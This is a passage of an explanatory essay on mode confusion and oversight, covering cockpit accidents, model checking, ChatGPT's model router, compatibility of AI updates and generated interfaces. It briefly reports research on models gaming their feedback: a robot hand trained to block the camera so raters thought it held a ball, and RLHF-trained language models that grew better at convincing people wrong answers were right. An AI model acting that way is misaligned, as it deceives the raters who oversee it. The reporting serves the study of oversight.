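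The investigators considered it "quite probable", in the FAA's translation, that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode or made an error with the displayed value, but they did not prove that the pilots had confused the modes. They judged a fault in the panel very improbable, although a malfunction discovered in another panel in September 1992 could make that panel send the autopilot a different value from the one it displayed.

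The Commission found fault with both the crew and the design. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, it criticised the pilots' cross-checking, but argued that something could disrupt a crew's checks again "whatever the level of training may be". It also found that the control encouraged mix-ups. It recommended an unambiguous display in normal units, and asked for the selected value to appear on the main flight display as well. The panel still has both modes, but it was later changed to show all four digits, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300" and no longer looks like a value from the other mode.

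The cockpit already had a mode label. European certification rules required an indication of the active mode and any modes the pilot had armed, and did not accept a button's position as sufficient. The Commission thought such labels were too weak because pilots had to look directly at small letters and numbers and then work out what they meant. A crew glancing at the panel could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing.

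### Comparing the machine with the pilot's model

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to look for problems like those investigators found after the Strasbourg crash, but in a design before anyone flies it. The method represents the autopilot as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and rules for how events move it from one to another. It represents the pilot's mental model in the same way. A program called a model checker then gives both machines the same events, in every possible order, and looks for a point where their states don't match.

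Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One crew had to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 feet. Setting the new altitude armed a function called altitude capture, which should have levelled the aircraft there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered capture mode to begin levelling off, and this disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with no altitude limit. As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed, but the captain's adjustment had unintentionally cancelled the capture. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

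To reproduce the problem, Rushby needed only three pieces of information:

- the autopilot's vertical mode
- whether the capture function is armed
- whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude

The pilot's model is simple. Once armed, the function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The actual autopilot will stop the climb if the function is armed or if the capture mode is already active. For the model to be right, the following has to hold in every state:

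pilot expects a stop = (capture armed OR capture mode active)

The program found this sequence, which breaks the rule.

| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot stop the climb? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
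| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The pilot's model leaves out the capture mode, but in the third row the pilot still correctly predicts that the aircraft will level off. The error appears only after the next action. A user's model can therefore be simpler than the machine, as long as the missing details don't lead to a wrong prediction.

The search took about a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed, which kept the capture function armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. The program found that if the pilot chose to hold the current altitude in the meantime, the autopilot now disarmed capture, but the pilot's model still had it armed. After Rushby corrected this, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel capture once levelling-off had begun, the aircraft would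 level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the two descriptions finally agreed in all seven reachable states.

Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes forgets whether capture is armed. In the repaired design, a light that showed the function's true state was enough to prevent surprises after any pilot action, if the pilot looked at it before acting. The method could test whether the light gave the right information, but not whether a busy pilot would look at it.

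The method has other limits. Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, so an analyst has to construct a plausible one from training material or expert advice. Rushby did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real MD-88. So a clean result applies only to the analyst's models of the machine and the pilot. But a model checker can cover every sequence of events in a simplified design, including ones no test pilot thinks to try, while a simulator test can cover only a few.

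In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann developed a related test of whether a user's model of a machine is adequate for a task. The test first identifies which machine states the user needs to tell apart and which differences do not matter to the task. It then pairs the machine's starting state with the user's starting belief and follows every event from there. An event the user can observe may change both the state and the belief, while one the user cannot observe changes only the state.

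The invoice assistant with its merged payment tool would fail this test in three ways, any one of which makes the clerk's model inadequate. First, the machine is in the state "paid" while the clerk still believes it is in "prepared", a mismatch that Degani and Heymann call an error state. Second, the clerk's model includes a "hold" action that no longer works, which they call an augmenting state. Third, the clerk could now request a refund, but the model leaves this option out because it treats the payment as only prepared. This is a blocking state.

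These conditions apply to the interface as well as the user's knowledge, because training cannot make up for a state that the display does not show, as with Degani's cruise control. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found a comparable fault in an autopilot then in use, where pilots could not reliably predict what certain actions would do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MD-88 captain knew that altitude capture existed, but when the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, its pilots had not been told about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added this software because the new model's larger engines affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the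 flaps up, and a pilot flying by hand would reasonably have assumed that the autopilot was not involved.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, and that the crew had more difficulty responding because their manuals and training did not cover MCAS. The NTSB said in a 2019 safety recommendation report that Boeing's safety assessment had not adequately considered how the many alerts set off by one fault could affect pilots.

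In the Strasbourg case, the Air Inter crew had been trained on both modes and could have read the mode label and the selected number. The Lion Air crew, by contrast, had no name or description to recall for what was happening. Under Degani and Heymann's test, their mental model of the aircraft lacked the relevant part of the machine.

Telling pilots about MCAS was necessary, but it did not prevent a second accident. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions for stopping unwanted nose-down movement. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but then could not move it by hand. The flight data show that the electric system was working again shortly before the final dive, in which 157 people died.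 When the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in 2020, it required changes to MCAS as well as new training. The software now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the measured angle becomes too steep, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

### The dispute over adaptive automation

In the 1990s, some researchers wanted cockpit automation to change more often. They proposed adaptive automation, in which a computer and a person exchange tasks as conditions change. For example, the computer might take over a task when the pilot is busy and return it when the workload falls. Supporters thought this would help pilots when help was most useful and, by returning tasks regularly, reduce the loss of practice that Bainbridge had described.

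Billings and Woods (1994), in *Concerns About Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, warned that pilots might be unable to predict what adaptive automation would do. The 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had trouble anticipating even modes that followed fixed rules. With adaptive automation, pilots would also have to keep track of which tasks were theirs, and the system could take over a task or hand one back during the busiest part of a flight.

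Supporters replied with experiments, including a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people did several simulated flying tasks while a computer monitored the engines. They were supposed to notice when the computer missed a fault, but rarely did in the first 40 minutes. In two of the groups, participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the computer took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures. In one of these groups, only people who had been monitoring poorly were given the task.

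Hilburn, Jorna and colleagues reported another benefit in 1997, when they studied air traffic controllers using software that advised them on aircraft descents. Physical measures such as pupil size suggested that the controllers' workload was lower when the software appeared only during heavy traffic than when it appeared all the time or only in light traffic.

These results support the claim that changing who does a task can improve human monitoring. They do not settle Billings and Woods's objection, because each experiment varied a single aid or task under a fairly simple rule. Neither experiment tested a cockpit in which several functions shifted between pilot and automation at once, or measured how often people lost track of their responsibilities. A system that reassigned tasks at announced times might keep much of the benefit and remain predictable, but it would respond less closely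 to the pilot's needs.

Another option is to let pilots decide how much automation to use. Sarter and Woods found that experienced pilots already adjusted it to suit the situation. When they had to join a new course at low altitude, 93% chose a simple mode on the control panel, which they could set without looking down for long. When they had to descend from 29,000 feet, 79% preferred to program the flight management computer because they had more time. Most trainees made the opposite choices. Giving pilots control worked best for those who already understood the options, and it added a decision to their workload.

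### When the list of modes is not fixed

An airliner may have more modes than its pilots can easily remember, but its manufacturer can list them. Regulators certify the software, airlines train crews on it, and its modes normally stay the same from one flight to the next. Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS and could describe it, even though pilots did not know about it. An AI system that changes its tools or instructions can create a state that nobody has listed. Automatic switching between existing models, as in ChatGPT, is closer to the cockpit case because the company knows which models it has.

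Model checking could help with some changes. If an agent combined two payment tools, its harness could repeat the search for mismatches before allowing the new tool to run. Rushby's search took less than a second, but his autopilot had only a few states and exact rules. An AI model may respond differently to small changes in wording, and nobody can reduce its possible behaviour to a short list of states. A check could still cover the harness around the model, including when the harness asks for permission and whether it can release money.

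Users would also have to update their knowledge after each change, which can be slow even for trained pilots. Air Inter gave its A320 pilots 55 hours of classes on the aircraft's systems and 76 hours in simulators, training that the Commission ranked among the best internationally. Yet in its *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations*, the Commission concluded that pilots needed about a year of active experience to fully understand an aircraft of that generation. Someone overseeing an agent that rewrites its tools every week would not get a year of experience with any one version.

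## ChatGPT's automatic model switching and the cost of AI updates

People who use a chatbot usually discover changes while using it, whereas pilots train before they fly with a new autopilot. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to GPT-5, a system that chose which AI model would answer each message. Paying users had previously chosen from a menu of models whose names, such as GPT-4o and o3, gave little hint of what each was for. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI promised customers that they would no longer need to pick the "right" model for a task.

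### The GPT-5 router

The name GPT-5 covered several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, handled harder ones. A program called a router picked between them for each request based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the answer would need tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over, so a message to GPT-5 could go to any of four models.

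According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users could override the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking. When the router itself chose the reasoning model, the screen showed that ChatGPT was thinking and included a button for a quicker answer. Replies from the fast model had no comparable indicator, so a user who expected careful reasoning had to notice that the thinking message was missing, much as the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had to notice that a pointer had disappeared.

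The router failed almost at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down for much of the previous day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". People had been judging GPT-5 without knowing that part of it was broken. In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering, make it easier to turn on reasoning manually, and let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting when the router switched models. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) discussed the complaints alongside the high expectations the company had built up over a long wait, so the router was probably not the only reason for the disappointment.

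On 12 August, OpenAI added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. The same day, Goldman (2025) suggested in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that routing might still be the future of AI.

Some evidence suggested that automatic switching helped people. Altman wrote on X on 10 August that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Most free users had apparently never tried these slower models, and the router gave them some of the benefit without their needing to know what a reasoning model was. But these figures measure use, not answer quality, and some Plus users may have selected Thinking themselves.

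### Switches that overrode the user's choice

In September 2025, OpenAI began using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected another model. Late that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. On 3 October, after retraining its fast model to handle such conversations, OpenAI began sending them to that model instead because it could reply sooner.

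There is a good case for switching models when a user is in crisis, because the user is in no position to compare models and a better reply may matter more than a consistent one. Disclosure was the weak point. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked, but a user with no reason to suspect a switch would not ask. Someone who had picked GPT-4o for its familiar manner could receive a reply in a different tone while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

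A setting can also change while its label stays the same. In September 2025, OpenAI let paying users choose how long the reasoning model thought, with settings that included Standard and Extended. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update also shortened Extended by mistake. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and described the episode in that day's release notes. For 25 days, Extended had given users less thinking time than before, and the only sign was that answers came sooner and were perhaps a little worse.

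### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching. On 11 December 2025, it ended switching for users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, "to maximize choice", and gave them the fast model unless they selected Thinking. For Plus and the more expensive Pro plan, switching became an optional setting, which OpenAI retired on 14 September 2026. By then, OpenAI had combined the fast and reasoning models, as it had said it planned to do in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that one model would now produce both quick and considered answers for paying users. OpenAI wrote that asking for more effort should feel as if the model is taking extra time, not like a switch to a different model.

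As of early December 2026, most paying users choose GPT-6 and set a slider to Instant, Medium or High, with an Extra High level on some plans. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers all four levels, and a separate Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users have one default model and a "Think" button for harder questions. The help page lists that default model as GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI's release note of 7 October 2026 lists it as GPT-6 Luna.

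Some automatic changes remain:

- ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.
- A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium.
- In the Business plan, a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking while the user has Instant selected.
- When GPT-6 arrived, people who had chosen "Latest" moved to it, while those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed where they were.

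The "Latest" rule is easy to predict. Users can get the newest model automatically or keep a particular version for a time. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.2 models in June 2026, it said that models generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor appears. Old conversations then continue on a newer model. However, a model's behaviour can change under the same name even before it is retired. OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 and how it handled advice and complex instructions on 24 June.

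### How far this resembles a change of mode

The GPT-5 router's choice of model worked like a mode. Two people could type the same question and get a quick reply or a long piece of reasoning, depending on which model the router chose. As in the cockpit, the mode could change without a command from the user, and the user could be wrong about which mode was active. The phrase "think hard about this" also worked as a control, although it looked like ordinary text, much as the altitude knob at Bangalore also changed the descent mode.

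But a pilot can learn much more from a list of modes than a ChatGPT user can from a list of models. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is in vertical speed mode can predict how the aircraft will climb, while a user who knows that the reasoning model is active can predict only that the answer is likely to be slower and better. The same model may also word its answer differently, or reach a different conclusion, when someone asks the same question again. Users therefore can't reliably tell whether ChatGPT has switched models from how odd or normal a reply looks.

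The router's switching rules also differed from an autopilot's, which are fixed, so a program like Rushby's can check them. OpenAI trained its router continuously on data about what users did, so the boundary between an "easy" and a "hard" question could shift from week to week. Nobody could have given users a short rule for when the model would switch, and a rule they learned in August might not have held in October.

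In ordinary chat, the consequences are usually milder than in a cockpit because the user reads the answer before acting on it. Reading it protects the user less when they can't judge the answer, and there is no such protection when an agent acts on the model's output directly. If the invoice assistant switched to a cheaper model after reaching a usage limit, the clerk's screen and written rules would stay the same, but the new model might miss a changed bank account number.

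### A better model can make a team worse

Even if users always know which model they are using, an update may invalidate what they have learned about its mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, six years before the GPT-5 launch. Eric Horvitz, who had earlier proposed the rules for LookOut, was a co-author.

In their experiment, online workers played factory inspectors deciding whether objects on a production line were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or work out the answer independently. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern in the objects' visible features, so an attentive worker could learn when not to trust it. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer earned nothing. With an AI that was right 80% of the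 time, a worker who accepted every recommendation would make no money on average (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16) and could earn more only by learning where the AI failed.

Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The workers did better when the new AI made mistakes only where the old one had. When the new AI was more accurate overall but failed on some objects that the old one had judged correctly, the team's performance fell, because the workers kept trusting it in cases where the old one had always been right.

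Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the new model makes no new mistakes. A more accurate model can still score below 1, as in this invented example. The old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user knows which 20 it gets wrong and always checks those correctly. The new model is right on 90 cases, but these include only 70 of the 80 that the old model got right, so compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875.

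| Out of 100 cases | Old model | New model, before the user relearns | New model, after the user relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| User accepts without checking | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Mistakes among the accepted cases | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| User checks | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Team is right | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Before relearning, the user spends time on 20 cases that the new model now gets right and accepts all ten of its mistakes. If the old model's accuracy is *a* and compatibility is *C*, the share of cases that this team gets right is

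1 − *a* × (1 − *C*)

which here is 1 − 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.9. The new model's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula. With all ten mistakes among the 20 cases that the user already checks, compatibility would be 1 and the team would still get everything right. Two models that are both 90% accurate can thus leave the team at 90 or at 100.

Once the user has relearned the system's errors, the update halves the checking. Whether that outweighs the earlier mistakes depends on how long relearning takes. Suppose the invoice clerk needs 200 invoices to discover the new pattern of errors, so 20 mistakes get through, and each takes as much work to correct as 30 checks. The mistakes then add as much work as 600 checks. The update saves ten checks per 100 invoices, so the clerk needs another 6,000 invoices to make up for the extra work. At 1,000 invoices a month, that would take about six months,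 if no other update changed the pattern in the meantime.

The example assumes a user with perfect knowledge of the old model, which makes the effect as clear as possible. Someone who checked 20 cases at random would benefit from the more accurate model wherever its errors fell. An incompatible update therefore does the most harm to people who have worked to learn a system's weaknesses, and an organisation would want these people overseeing it.

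### Reducing new mistakes

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They trained one model on a small set of examples and a second on a larger set. The second was more accurate, but it often got cases wrong that the first had got right. They then added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

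ordinary error + λ × error on cases that the old model got right

Raising λ increases the penalty for new mistakes, so training avoids them, though this sometimes reduces overall accuracy a little. Developers could often gain much of the compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but they first had to measure compatibility.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) found that new mistakes can appear even when developers retrain a model on similar data, because training involves random choices. Larger but noisier training sets often raised accuracy while reducing backward compatibility.

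Updates to language models can also introduce new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, compared successive versions of several language models after identical training for particular tasks. On a range of tasks, the new version got some cases wrong that the old one had got right, which the paper calls "negative flips". An extra training step to preserve the old correct answers reduced these by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

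Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily ignore these marks, but they broke any program that ran the answer unedited. The code itself had not necessarily become worse, but for people who had built tools on the March version, the update had the same effect as a new fault.

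These later studies compared models but did not test people working with them, so the evidence that incompatible updates harm teams still comes mainly from a simple game with clear right answers. ChatGPT's users ask about everything from recipes to contracts, and few could say where it tends to fail. The harm is probably small for most casual users, but it is likely to be larger for someone who has used one model on the same kind of document every day for months.

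Companies seldom publish the numbers such a person would need. In an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, OpenAI found that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That is a large improvement, but readers cannot tell from it how many of the remaining errors were on questions the older model had answered correctly. A more consistent tone between quick and considered answers could also make a change in reliability harder to notice.

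### Microsoft's guidelines on updates

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, published in 2019 by Amershi, Weld and colleagues at Microsoft, condenses more than 150 published recommendations into 18 guidelines for designers. One is to "update and adapt cautiously" by limiting disruptive changes to the system's behaviour. Another is to notify users when the system adds or updates its capabilities. A third is to provide global controls, so that users can set what the system monitors and how it behaves.

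To test the guidelines, the researchers asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of each being followed or broken in 20 popular products, including email programs, navigation apps and voice assistants, and used the results to reword guidelines that people found unclear. The study showed that designers could recognise the guidelines in real software, but it did not measure whether cautious updates or notices helped users catch errors. In a later study, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked people to compare descriptions of products that followed or violated a guideline. This showed which designs people thought they would prefer, but not necessarily what they would notice at work. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is stronger evidence for limiting disruptive change because it measured performance.

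OpenAI followed parts of this advice after its difficult launch. When it replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept the older models available for three months so people could compare them. It also publishes dated notes of changes, including the accidental cut to Extended thinking. But a public list is a weak way to notify users. On 29 September 2026 alone, OpenAI posted 16 entries, covering subscriptions, meeting notes and code reviews as well as a new model. A user who only wanted to know whether a familiar setting had changed would have had to read them all. A short message beside the setting, shown once to the people who use it, would probably reach more of them.

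Notices and cautious updates also have drawbacks. Holding back an update to protect compatibility leaves users with mistakes the developer already knows how to fix, and keeping old models running takes computing power. A 90-day overlap could do real harm when the update is a safety fix, such as better replies to people in distress.

### False beliefs in the feedback that trains AI

A user's mistaken belief can also affect the system's later behaviour, because developers train many AI models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs based on what they believe the model did, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

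*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from raters who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on camera to be holding it, so the raters approved. Training then rewarded the hand for getting between the ball and the camera. Similar errors have occurred with language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had limited time to assess models' answers to reading and programming questions. After training on human feedback, the models became better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

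Lang and Forré propose to correct for this by modelling what the rater believes. They assume that a person values certain features of behaviour, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. The true value of a piece of behaviour is then

sum over all features of (how far the feature is present × how much the rater values it)

while the score that the rater gives is

sum over all features of (how far the rater believes it is present × how much the rater values it)

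The two totals differ when the belief is false. If holding the ball is worth 1 point, a hand that only blocks the view has a true value of 0 but receives a score of 1. Ordinary training credits that point to blocking the view. A developer who knew that the rater believed the hand was holding the ball could credit the point to holding instead, and so draw the correct conclusion from a mistaken rating.

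Knowing what a rater believes is not always enough to work out how much each feature is worth. Suppose there are two features, holding the ball and being close to it, and the rater believes that both are present in every video that scores 1. Holding might be worth 1 point and closeness nothing, or the other way round, and the scores would fit either. A video of the hand close to a ball that it plainly isn't holding could resolve this. If the rater gives it 0, closeness is worth nothing and holding is worth 1 point. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the uncertainty disappears when raters' beliefs together cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

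Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. Like Rushby's method, it relies on a guess about what people believe, and it also needs a guess about which features they care about. They show that an approximate model of the rater can be good enough if it can represent everything the true model could, and they suggest using large AI models to build it. The correction would then depend on another AI system, whose model of the rater could be wrong. That model could also become outdated, because a rater who learned to judge one version of an AI may misread the next.

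The GPT-5 router shows how this might happen outside a laboratory. OpenAI trained it partly on when users switched models and which responses they preferred. A user might get a poor reply from the fast model but believe that the reasoning model wrote it. That user would see no point in switching to the reasoning model and would give up. The router would then get no signal that it had chosen the wrong model, and may make the same choice for the next person who asks that question. If ChatGPT had shown which model answered, the user would have had a reason to try the reasoning model, and that switch would have given the router a correction to learn from.

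## Interfaces that ChatGPT and Google generate for each request

ChatGPT's router changed which model wrote an answer, but users still usually got text on a familiar page. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can now also reply with a generated interface, which is a screen, form or control that an AI model creates for that request. Someone who asks how to split a restaurant bill may get a working calculator instead of a paragraph, and may get a different calculator the next time.

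In the menu experiments, people lost time when a command was moved from where they had learned to find it. A newly generated page has no learned layout to disrupt, but the user has never seen it before and does not know which controls work or where the numbers come from. Usually no designer or tester has looked at the page first.

### How Google's system builds a page

Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025), in *Generative UI*, describe the system that Google introduced on 18 November 2025. It uses the Gemini 3 Pro model and works in roughly five steps:

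1. The user types a request, which can be as short as one word. The system adds Google's own instructions, which cover the goal, how to plan, examples, technical specifications, tool manuals and tips for avoiding common errors.
2. The model calls tools, such as web search and image generation, when it needs them. A server either returns the results to the model, which improves quality, or sends them straight to the user's browser, which saves time.
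3. The model writes the page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages that set a web page's content, appearance and behaviour.
4. Other programs, called post-processors, correct common problems in what the model wrote.
5. The browser runs the code, and the user sees a page with working controls.

Because of the shortcut in the second step, the model may write a page around a picture it has never examined. The third step matters more for oversight, because the reasoning behind a generated page can be in code that few users will open, whereas users can read any reasoning the model gives in a text answer.

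Google released the system in the Gemini app and Google Search on the same day. In the Gemini app, it powers an experiment called dynamic view, which designs a page to suit both the question and the audience. An explanation of gut bacteria for a five-year-old gets different features from one for an adult. A second experiment, visual layout, started at the same time, and Google warned that users might at first see only one of the two. In Search, the system became part of AI Mode for paying subscribers in the United States who selected "Thinking" from a menu. In one of Google's examples, a user asks how cells copy DNA into RNA, and the system responds with an interactive page.

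Google can set the system to give every page in a product the same style. Its examples include pages about pizza and flamingos in matching green. Buttons may still behave differently from page to page. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that a page can take a minute or more to generate and that the results sometimes contain inaccuracies.

### Intelligent UI in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched its version, Intelligent UI, with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026. In its launch summary, OpenAI promised faster answers, with visual content and interactive experiences that people could use directly. Paying users got the feature first, and Free and Go users were due to start receiving it the next day, according to the release notes.

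ChatGPT's model decides whether an answer needs more than text. According to OpenAI, it can add side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games, or give a simple text answer when that works best. Users can also ask for a more interactive answer at any time. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a lamb roast menu. ChatGPT produced pictures of the dishes and a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests.

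Wheatley reports that ChatGPT assembles these visuals from a library of components that OpenAI trained the models on. Google's model instead writes the code for a whole page. A library should make ChatGPT's screens more predictable, because a slider can look and respond the same way in every conversation, but the model could still connect the slider to the wrong calculation.

An answer can also grow while the user is reading it. GPT-6 can start replying while it is still thinking or using tools, then add findings without another prompt. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that interactive content on the web could now also appear in stages while ChatGPT was still creating it. Users wait less and can stop an answer early if they see it going wrong, but they may also act on it before it is complete. For example, someone comparing two flights might see a table that looks finished and book the cheaper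 one while ChatGPT is still checking baggage fees that would have changed the decision. Users therefore need to know whether such an answer is complete.

Users can turn Intelligent UI down but cannot fully turn it off. On the web, the "Layout and visuals" setting reduces visual elements, but OpenAI warns that some may still appear and that the setting is not a text-only mode. The Pro level does not support Intelligent UI, but it requires a more expensive plan and is meant for longer, more difficult tasks. Changing how one conversation looks does not affect the user's other chats.

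Asking for plain text in ordinary language may not be reliable either. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Add Global On/Off Toggles for Canvas and Writing Blocks*, a user complained that ChatGPT sometimes used these two other formats for written work, even though the user had told it in both custom instructions and memory not to do so without an explicit request. This is only one person's complaint, but it shows why the user wanted a switch. Software applies a switch the same way every time, while a model may give a written preference more weight in one conversation than in another.

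### What people prefer

Most of the evidence that generated interfaces help people comes from asking them which answer they prefer. Google had human experts make websites for a set of prompts, then had raters compare its generated pages with those sites, with the top Google Search result for the same query, and with ordinary model answers in plain text or simple formatting. Raters liked the experts' sites best, followed closely by the generated pages, and liked the other options much less. Pages generated by Google's newest models did substantially better than those generated by older ones.

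Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, which compared generated interfaces with ordinary chat. They reported that generated interfaces improved human preference by up to 72%. This was the best case, so the typical gain was smaller.

In Google's comparison, raters judged pages that a model produced in minutes to be almost as good as work by human experts, which is a good reason to build such interfaces. However, the comparison ignored the time each page took to generate, and people might have rated the pages lower if they had waited a minute for them.

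People can like an answer without being able to oversee the system that produced it. Similarly, the PowerPoint beginners liked the minimal interface even though it left them less aware of the program's functions. A rater comparing two pages may not know that one contains a wrong number, and a clear layout could make that number more convincing. To measure oversight, researchers could put the same error in a text answer and in a generated page, let people use each for a real task, and count how many found the error. Google's comparison measured preference and did not include such a test.

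Either result is plausible. An interactive page lets people test an answer. A cook can double the number of guests and see whether the amount of lamb doubles, which is easier than checking a recipe line by line. But a test can miss a fault. Suppose a generated bill splitter rounds each person's share down to a whole euro. For four people, it correctly shows €30 each on a €120 bill, but it shows €32 each on a €130 bill, which leaves the group €2 short. Someone who tried only the first bill would have no reason to distrust it. A text answer that included the sentence "round each share down" would have revealed the fault without testing.

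### Keeping a page working through five revisions

People rarely stop at the first version of a page. They ask for a filter, then another column, then a button that sends the result somewhere, and the model can break something with each change. *EVOGENUI-BENCH* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models keep a page working through such a sequence. It tested eight models on 150 tasks, each with an initial request and four revisions.

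A third of the tasks involved presenting information clearly. Another third required interactive pages, such as simulators, and the rest required pages that read and changed records in an outside system. One task in this last group required a pharmacy console for appealing an insurer's decision. Over five turns, the model had to let the user rehearse a change without saving it, make the change, confirm it, recover from a problem, and close the case with its history intact.

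At each turn, the model received the new request and its previous code, and returned a message to the user and the complete code for the new page. The researchers' software ran the page in a browser, where a second AI model tried out the controls. An AI evaluator then scored the turn from 1 to 5 on how clear the page was, whether the new and earlier requests worked, and whether the page, the code, the logs and the model's message were consistent. A turn passed only if all three scores were at least 4. When three people independently judged 240 of these turns, the automatic verdict matched their majority view 86.7% of the time.

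The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed 74.9% of its turns but passed all five turns in only 37.3% of tasks. That figure would have been 23.4% if its failures had been independent of one another. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, probably because some tasks were harder than others.

A third measure, adjacent pass retention, shows how well a working page survives the next request:

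retention = passing turns that follow a passing turn ÷ all turns that follow a passing turn

The calculation leaves out turns where the model's provider returned no response. Suppose a model passes turns 1 and 2, fails turn 3, then passes turns 4 and 5. Three turns follow a pass (turns 2, 3 and 5), and the model passed two of them, so retention is 67%. The model passed 80% of its turns but did not complete the task without a failure.

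| | Presenting information | Interactive pages | Pages using an outside system | Overall |
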